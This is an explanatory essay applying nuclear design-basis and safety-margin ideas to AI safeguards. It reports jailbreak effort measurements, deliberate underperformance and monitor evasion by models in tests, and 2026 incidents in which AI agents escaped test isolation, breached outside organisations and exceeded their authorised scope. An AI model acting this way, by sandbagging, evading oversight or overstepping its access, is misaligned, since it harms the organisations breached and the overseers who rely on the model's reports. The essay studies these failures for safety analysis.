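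Attacks were even harder to include. World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* reported that the EU-wide tests left out terrorism, and the European Commission describes a separate track for security. Belgium included terrorism in its own tests. For attacks on a plant's computers, however, its regulator, FANC, asked only which events the operator had considered and what protections existed, not how severe an attack the plant could survive. Such attacks have no obvious measure of severity comparable to a flood's height or an earthquake's ground acceleration.

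### Breaking AI safeguards on purpose

For misuse safeguards, the closest equivalent to the height of a flood is probably the effort an attacker puts in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured this effort by having testers pose as attackers and recording how many hours of expert time they need to find a universal jailbreak.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than 7 hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new attack. AISI had also broken the safeguards of every other system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of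 a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI's most recent published result measured in hours appears to be for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in spring 2026. OpenAI released that model with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The Decoder reported that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including those in which the model acted as an agent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives a figure of about six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards as they were before the update.

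The drop from 7 hours to 6 does not show that safeguards got slightly worse. The later test covered cyber attacks, and AISI finds that biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. A single timing is also weak evidence. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in each hour of work, one success after 7 hours is consistent with an average time of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours (a 95 per cent interval). Repeated trials by separate teams would narrow this range a great deal.

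FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures an attacker's effort in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports running the same automated attacks on four models, using several hundred thousand prompts in total. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop a jailbreak that worked in every area tested, and $24 was enough if it only had to work on cyber requests. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would probably cost more than $14,000.

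### From effort to margin

Once a developer has said which attacker a safeguard must withstand, these measurements can be turned into a margin:

margin = effort needed to break the safeguard ÷ effort the design-basis attacker can spend

If the design-basis attacker has $1,000, the top of the range for RAND's weakest class, the margin is 0.06 for Grok 4.5, under 0.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and probably over 14 for the other two. A margin below 1 is a failure, so Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail. For an attacker with $10,000, the limit of RAND's next class, the test shows only that the margin for the other two is probably over 1.4. RAND defined its classes for stealing weights, and its budgets cover a whole operation, so applying them here is an interpretation.

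The dollar figures also overstate the safeguards' strength. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort and doesn't learn from partial successes. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. AISI's hours understate the safeguards' strength against novices, who would take far longer than its specialist testers. Nobody has published a reliable rate for converting expert hours into novice hours, so AISI's figures can't yet be applied directly to an envelope defined by novices.

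A test that finds no jailbreak is weaker evidence than one that finds the breaking point. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases that rest on a developer's failure to find problems at release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. FAR.AI would probably agree, as it calls its results a floor rather than a certificate of safety. Its accompanying standard lists attacks that every frontier model should withstand, based on defences that other developers already use. This list is close to a design basis for misuse safeguards, though it is drawn from current good practice rather than from a description of the attackers.

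The effort scale also has a cliff edge, because both tests measure the effort needed to discover an attack, and using a published one may take only minutes. AISI's 10-minute result came from using a published attack. A safeguard with a margin of 14 may therefore have almost none a day later, even if the model and filter haven't changed. Automation could similarly reduce margins measured in expert hours. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For this hazard, the time a developer takes to notice and fix a published jailbreak may matter as much as the original margin.

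A developer can fix a published jailbreak on its own servers, but not in copies of the model that people have already downloaded. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack, which depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its defences. If a developer upgrades the model but not the weaker model that monitors it, the new system may even be easier to attack.

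### Why a score can understate a model

Developers also need to know how far a model is from a capability threshold. Test scores tend to overstate that distance because they also depend on the software around the model, which can be improved. This software, often called scaffolding, provides tools, stores intermediate results and decides when to stop. AISI spent two weeks improving it for one leading model, and the model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version reached a 25 per cent success rate with only about 13 per cent as many tokens as an unoptimised one, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make more than seven times as many attempts.

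Computing power matters in the same way. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the usual limits on the computing power an agent may use changed both its measured ability and how fast the frontier seemed to move. The Decoder reports that success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 per cent, and that newer models gained more from a larger budget. A fixed budget therefore understates the ability of new models most, and a developer is trying to place these models inside or outside the envelope. In notes on metrics from July 2026, METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is fine where extra spending barely changes it, but that the metric has to account for spending where it raises the score a lot.

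A model might also hide its abilities during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly when testers told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. The lack of an alert from a monitor is therefore weak evidence that a low score is genuine, though the result doesn't show that Astra hid abilities in its real evaluations.

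These effects matter most when a safeguard depends on a single score. Suppose a model scores 63 per cent on a test with standard software, which treats all companies' models alike, and 100 per cent with software that uses the model developer's own features for managing context.

If the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that scored 80 per cent or more, this model would be 17 points below the threshold in one set-up and 20 points above it in the other. An allowance of 10 points, about what AISI gained from better scaffolding, would not cover the gap. The gap may be much smaller on a real test, but a developer can't assume that without checking.

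A threshold set on a score therefore has to specify the software, the tools and the budget. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but a design basis needs an upper bound. The developer should therefore test with the best set-up that an attacker could plausibly obtain, including the developer's own features if customers can use them, and then add an allowance for improvements that nobody has found yet. Reactor analysts similarly assume 102 per cent of licensed power to cover instrument errors, but they can estimate those errors much better than a developer can estimate undiscovered improvements.

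### The margin in the EU Code

Under the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice, companies that sign must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must reflect uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment, and the safeguards. For example, a model may gain abilities after the assessment, the assessment may have missed some of the model's abilities, and someone may get around the safeguards.

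This is a good list because it covers both ways the tests above can mislead. But the Code doesn't set a size or a unit for the margin. A company could comply meaningfully by assuming its model would score 20 points higher than measured and requiring its safeguards to resist an attacker with ten times the expected budget. It could also comply by just stating that its margin is appropriate, much as most countries did in the stress tests.

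No developer appears to have published a safeguard's margin in measurable units. FAR.AI observed in July 2026 that companies usually describe their safeguards by comparing a model with its predecessor, and OpenAI's documents on Astra mostly do the same. OpenAI calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In its account of the model's development, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59 per cent.

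That is useful evidence of progress, but it is a pass rate on a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't measure how much harder an attacker would have to try before the refusals stopped working. It also covers only the refusals, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind them. The hours or dollars needed to find the first universal jailbreak against the whole system would be closer to a measure of margin.

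### Layers that fail together

Developers often rely on several safeguards at once, an approach that engineers call defence in depth. If refusal training and a filter each miss 1 per cent of attacks, and their failures are independent, both miss only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause that defeats both. Let p be the failure rate of each layer and β the share of failures with a common cause:

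chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.11 per cent. A small overlap has made the combination eleven times worse. Adding a third layer with the same weakness hardly helps:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
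| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Ee and colleagues give the example of an American bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, which left only a low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation. Multiplying the failure rates of the four mechanisms would have greatly underestimated the risk, because one accident disabled three of them.

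In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended share weaknesses. They checked each technique against seven conditions in which it might fail, such as a sudden jump in capability, a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, or good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over to new situations. The techniques that are easiest to add to current models share the most weaknesses. Training on ratings from other AI models and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor are vulnerable to the same six conditions. Training on human ratings, the standard method, is vulnerable to five of those six.

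Two other techniques, AI debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering adjusts patterns inside the model, so collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that became deceptive early in training might evade it. Dung and Mai conclude that the main weakness the two techniques share is that good behaviour in training may not carry over. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, so the pairing remains a research proposal.

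Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. It identifies conditions under which a technique might fail but doesn't estimate how likely those conditions are, so it can't provide a value for β. Two techniques with the same theoretical weakness may also fail on different requests. The study leaves out monitoring and other measures that limit harm from a model that is already misaligned. Developers would want those measures as separate layers.

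For misuse safeguards, developers can measure the overlap between the layers' failures directly. Suppose they try 1,000 attacks, of which 100 get past the refusals and 100 would get past the filter. If the layers were independent, about 10 attacks would defeat both. If 60 do, the second layer adds much less protection than its own failure rate suggests. AISI's timings don't require this calculation when its testers attack the complete system, because an attack counts only if it gets through every layer.

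## What is planned and what has been done when the envelope is exceeded

Something may exceed a safeguard's margin, however large, and layers that share a weakness can all fail at once. Nuclear regulators therefore require plants to prepare for events outside the design basis. AI developers have also promised to act if a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 two had to do so.

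### How nuclear plants prepare for exceedance

*Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), an IAEA standard revised after Fukushima, requires designers to consider "design extension conditions", which are accidents worse than the design-basis accidents, including those in which the core melts. Analyses of these accidents may use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. The plant may be damaged beyond repair, but the release of radioactivity must stay within acceptable limits.

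IAEA training slides (2024) explain two further requirements. Each reactor on a site needs its own safety systems and its own extra equipment for these conditions, so that neighbouring reactors don't need the same pump at once. The equipment that ultimately prevents a large or early release also needs margin against hazards more severe than those in the design basis.

Emergency plans take time to carry out, so designers must "practically eliminate" any accident that could release radioactivity before the authorities can move people away. This means making the accident physically impossible or showing with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. The IAEA has a separate guide to this, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*. The Joint Project, a European network of environmental groups, says in its *Non Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023) that a low calculated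 probability is not enough on its own to support a claim of practical elimination.

After Fukushima, the American nuclear industry adopted a strategy called FLEX, which prepares plants for a loss of power and cooling whatever the cause. Operators begin with the plant's permanent equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site, and later bring in more from national depots. If the batteries last 8 hours and a crew needs 6 to connect a generator, the plant has 2 hours to spare, whether a flood, an earthquake or a mistake cut the power.

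The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* turned its post-Fukushima orders into a general rule. The Southeast Compact Commission's *NRC TO ISSUE FINAL RULE FOR MITIGATING SEVERE EVENTS AT U.S. REACTORS* (2019) explains that plants must keep resources and procedures ready to cool the core and the spent fuel and to preserve the containment. The commissioners approved the rule three to two and gave plants two years to comply, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. The eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* shows that the rule was still in force in July 2026.

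The commissioners also weakened their staff's draft. The NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* records that they removed the requirement for drills, although the guidance still covers them. They also removed the requirement to deal with newly re-estimated hazards, and the NRC has instead reviewed the new estimates plant by plant. The final rule requires plants to protect the portable equipment only against natural hazards of design-basis size. A flood big enough to make the spare pumps necessary could therefore reach them too, unless the plant stores them higher than the rule requires.

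Public authorities are responsible for the emergency response outside a reactor's fence. Around a large American reactor, they plan evacuation or shelter within about 10 miles and controls on food and water within about 50. The operator has 15 minutes to declare an emergency once signs of it are available, and 15 more to notify state and local officials. The operator and officials rehearse the plan together every two years.

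### Anticipation or resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general case for this kind of preparation in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. Anticipation works well when people know what is coming and what to do about it. When they know neither, Wildavsky argued, they will put most of their effort into dangers that never arrive and have less left for the one that does. He preferred general resources, such as money, knowledge and spare capacity, and many small trials that reveal what is dangerous.

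Suppose ten hazards are equally likely and equally harmful, only one will occur, and a company can afford to prevent four of them completely. On average, prevention removes 40 per cent of the harm. Spending the same money on a general response would be better if the response removed 60 per cent of the harm from any hazard, but worse if it removed only 30 per cent. The argument for relying on response therefore depends on how well people can respond. Learning by trial and error also requires that they survive the errors.

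Nuclear regulators make a similar distinction. They rely on pumps and evacuation where there is time to use them, and require prevention where there isn't. The same reasoning would favour resilience for an AI model running on its developer's own servers, where staff can switch it off, and anticipation for harms that nobody can reverse.

### What AI developers promise

Company safety policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before suitable safeguards are ready, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attaches such conditions to its High and Critical levels, and a board committee oversees the company leaders who apply them.

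Developers' safety commitments are weaker than they look because developers can change the conditions. Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. In April 2025, OpenAI had already said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

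Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development, and the AI newsletter Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". The obvious objection is that the change removes the promise when it matters most, in a close race, where a developer is under the greatest pressure to proceed without adequate safeguards. A developer with a long lead can stop more easily, even without a promise. Anthropic's argument is still serious, since a pledge that a company would break under pressure gives outsiders false confidence. But it supports a rule that binds all developers, and in February 2026 no such rule existed to replace the pledge.

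The longer a developer pauses alone, the more competitive advantage it loses. At the faster of METR's doubling times, 89 days, a rival that continued would increase its models' time horizon by about 9 per cent in 11 days and about 39 per cent in six weeks. A developer may therefore be willing to pause alone for long enough to repair software, but not for long enough to build a secure data centre.

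Companies also promise to respond to incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes an incident response plan with steps for detecting, investigating and containing incidents and reporting them to the authorities. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for releasing a model "may no longer hold". Writing these conditions down in advance is good practice because it gives staff something to monitor. But the public description doesn't specify which event would stop which activity, or how fast.

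The laws behind these plans allow much more time to report incidents than nuclear rules do. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, so a break-in by an AI agent that hurts nobody may not qualify, even though investigators of near misses would want to hear about it.

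### Preparing governments

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) assesses the US government's ability to detect, prevent and respond to three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor who steals a model's weights, and users who get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its approach comes from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare without knowing the details or likelihood of the threat.

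Their suggestions for a response are practical. Officials may need to stop the development or use of a dangerous system quickly, so they need to know where the major data centres are and be able to shut one down. They also need a way to get a credible warning to senior security officials, and advisers who can explain it. As with FLEX, most of this would be useful whatever the cause of the emergency.

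Later measures, such as the reporting laws, have done more to inform governments than to give them a way to stop a system. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, is another example. It calls for stronger public institutions and for security requirements on companies that develop, host or use AI models. In each of the cases below, the company itself decided to stop.

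### The exceedances of 2026

During a cyber test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says nobody had instructed them to target the company. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

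OpenAI later confirmed that rating and released GPT-6 Astra in stages, with limits on cyber requests. It was the company's first model at that level (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). On 20 September, a different model gained limited internet access during training because of a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal.

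On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. It then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

| Case | Failed assumption or crossed threshold | Had the company written down the response? | How long did it last? | Who checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's August pause | Isolation would contain the agents; Astra might also be Critical | Partly: it required safeguards for a Critical model in development, but no particular pause | Two weeks; the largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach |
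| GPT-6 Astra's rating and restricted release | OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Yes in outline, though OpenAI settled the access limits at the time | Restrictions continued for its successor in November | OpenAI; the UK's AISI and Apollo Research ran some tests |
| OpenAI's September pause | The training environment had no route to the internet | A rule from August covered the affected activity, but the pause was much wider | 11 days | OpenAI, using its own models as attackers |
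| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | The model would stay within its authorised scope | Yes in outline: no release while the remaining risk is too high | No October release; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's halted tests and training environments | Cyber tests would not reach real organisations | Apparently not as a specific public commitment | Several weeks for the training environments | Known mainly from Anthropic's own account |

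The written plans worked best for Astra's rating. On 7 August, OpenAI applied its strictest controls before it had settled whether the model was Critical. This follows the sound principle in its governance framework of assuming that a model has crossed a threshold if tests can't rule it out.

The response to the break-in was mostly improvised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model*, 2026), but that promise does not specify what the action will be. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework while applying it. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team responsible for this work, which the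 company denied.

Some of the improvised measures became rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the affected activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

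OpenAI also built a central stop control called Control Room. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that Control Room can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. It acts through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no off switch of its own. FLEX is similar in that its pumps work regardless of what disabled the permanent ones.

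### What has happened since October

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as it announced on the 23rd. Before resuming, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found. It reported no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. These results are better evidence about detection than about containment, and they come from OpenAI, which wanted to resume training.

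METR and Redwood Research disclosed on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

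In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and Astra is the company's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5 per cent of attempts in an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed browser flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra failed the test's 15 hardest challenges.

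OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so an increase of 22 percentage points crossed no threshold, although it could matter as much to defenders as the step from High to Critical. Once a model reaches the top level, the company needs another way to decide when its safeguards have become too weak. One option is to retest the safeguards against each new model and record how much margin remains.

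The system card for GPT-6.2 also reports signs of weaker oversight. Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and it more often showed signs of recognising an evaluation. Both GPT-6.2 models initially resisted jailbreaks less well, so OpenAI tightened their refusals. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi credits the company with reporting this plainly but doubts that the safeguards would be enough "if it mattered most". The doubt is reasonable because the new stop rule depends on a monitor first detecting something.

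AISI's latest cyber test shows how much timing matters. Its specialists spent five months building a simulated company network and expected it to remain unsolved for at least several months. GPT-6.2 Astra obtained the target, an encrypted administrator password, in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor also succeeded every time, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the network had no staff watching for intruders. AISI still thought the results were more likely to understate the models' abilities than overstate them.

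The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the average was 15 hours. Under OpenAI's rules, a run that raised an alarm at the start should stop within about an hour: at most 30 minutes to issue the alert, 30 minutes to assess it and 35 seconds to stop the model. That would be more than four hours before the fastest run finished. If the monitor first raised the alarm after five hours, the fastest run would finish about 40 minutes before staff had to stop it.

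OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that both models and safeguards must pass a review before moving to the next stage.

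Outside evaluators are getting more access to OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

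On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge. It nevertheless delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

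OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is useful as the edge of an envelope because developers can calculate it during training, before a model has done anything dangerous.

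OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The company's proposed criterion for crossing the first limit, that developers should be able to monitor the model reliably, is more useful because it specifies something the safeguard must do, as a design basis should.

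### Two readings of these cases

The cases can support the view that plans for handling exceedances work. OpenAI identified a threshold before releasing the model that crossed it, withheld another model, and stopped training twice despite the cost. The pauses also led to a security fix. During the September tests, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its maintainers released a corrected version.

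But the safeguards failed often and the warnings came late. The next escape came only ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI had spent part of that time strengthening its research environments. It is unclear whether the training run that escaped in September was in one of the upgraded environments, since the company was still moving work into them in August. The Hugging Face attack ended on July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20.

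New tests did not settle the matter either, because passing a test based on the last incident was poor evidence about the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in an evaluation the company built from the July incident, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards. Within weeks, OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay within its scope.

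The frequency of these failures is a reason to redraw the envelope rather than abandon it. By the terms of the newest American nuclear framework, an agent's escape from its test environment is now an "anticipated" event, so it belongs inside the design basis. The developer should assume it will happen and show that monitors, network barriers and the stop control still prevent serious harm. OpenAI has moved in this direction by concluding that it should not rely on isolation alone.

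The cases are much weaker evidence that developers could handle a severe exceedance. In all of them, the company could still switch off its own models, and the known damage was limited. A model that concealed its actions for weeks, or copied itself to other computers, would remove the conditions that made a pause effective. Developers can learn about small errors from Wildavsky's small trials, but they can't infer from a series of recoverable incidents that the next one will also be recoverable.

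### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a model from its own service within minutes, but it can't withdraw weights it has published. Each copy is a complete working model that its owner can run offline and retrain to remove its refusals. The developer can take down the original file and ask hosting companies to delete theirs, which makes new copies harder to find, but it can't access or count the copies on other people's computers.

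Publication therefore removes most of the responses described above. The owner of a copy doesn't have to accept a stop control, a monitor or a later patch. The approval also can't expire with the model generation, since people can keep using an old model as long as they have a computer that runs it. When deciding whether to publish, the developer has to consider tools and techniques that users may add years later. Publication is the closest AI equivalent to a radioactive release that comes too early for evacuation, and by the reasoning used in nuclear safety, the developer should rule out serious harm before publishing.

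Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit how long a restriction on closed models is useful. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The gap varies by task and may be longer for dangerous skills than for popular benchmarks. If it is also three months for cyber attacks, restricting GPT-6 Astra in September gave defenders until about December, when attackers could run a comparable model without restrictions.

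The period in which defenders are exposed is:

exposure = time to confirm the danger + time to prepare − lag of open models

If evaluators need one month to confirm a new ability, and hospitals and utilities then need six more to secure their systems, a three-month lag leaves those institutions exposed for four months. An eight-month lag would leave one month to spare. Holding back a closed model may lengthen the lag a little, because competitors can't train on its answers, but they can still develop the same ability independently.

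Three months is short for the institutions involved. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report took longer to appear. Brotli's developers removed the cause of the flaw from their source code in February but did not release a new version, so most users had no corrected release until OpenAI reported the danger months later. The developers didn't know the flaw was a security problem, so they had no reason to hurry. An attacker with a capable open model might have recognized the vulnerability before they did.

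OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", when defenders can use the best cyber abilities before others get them. Developers can use this time to give trusted defenders access first and to report flaws to software maintainers. But OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2's tighter limits on misuse also prevent some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks.
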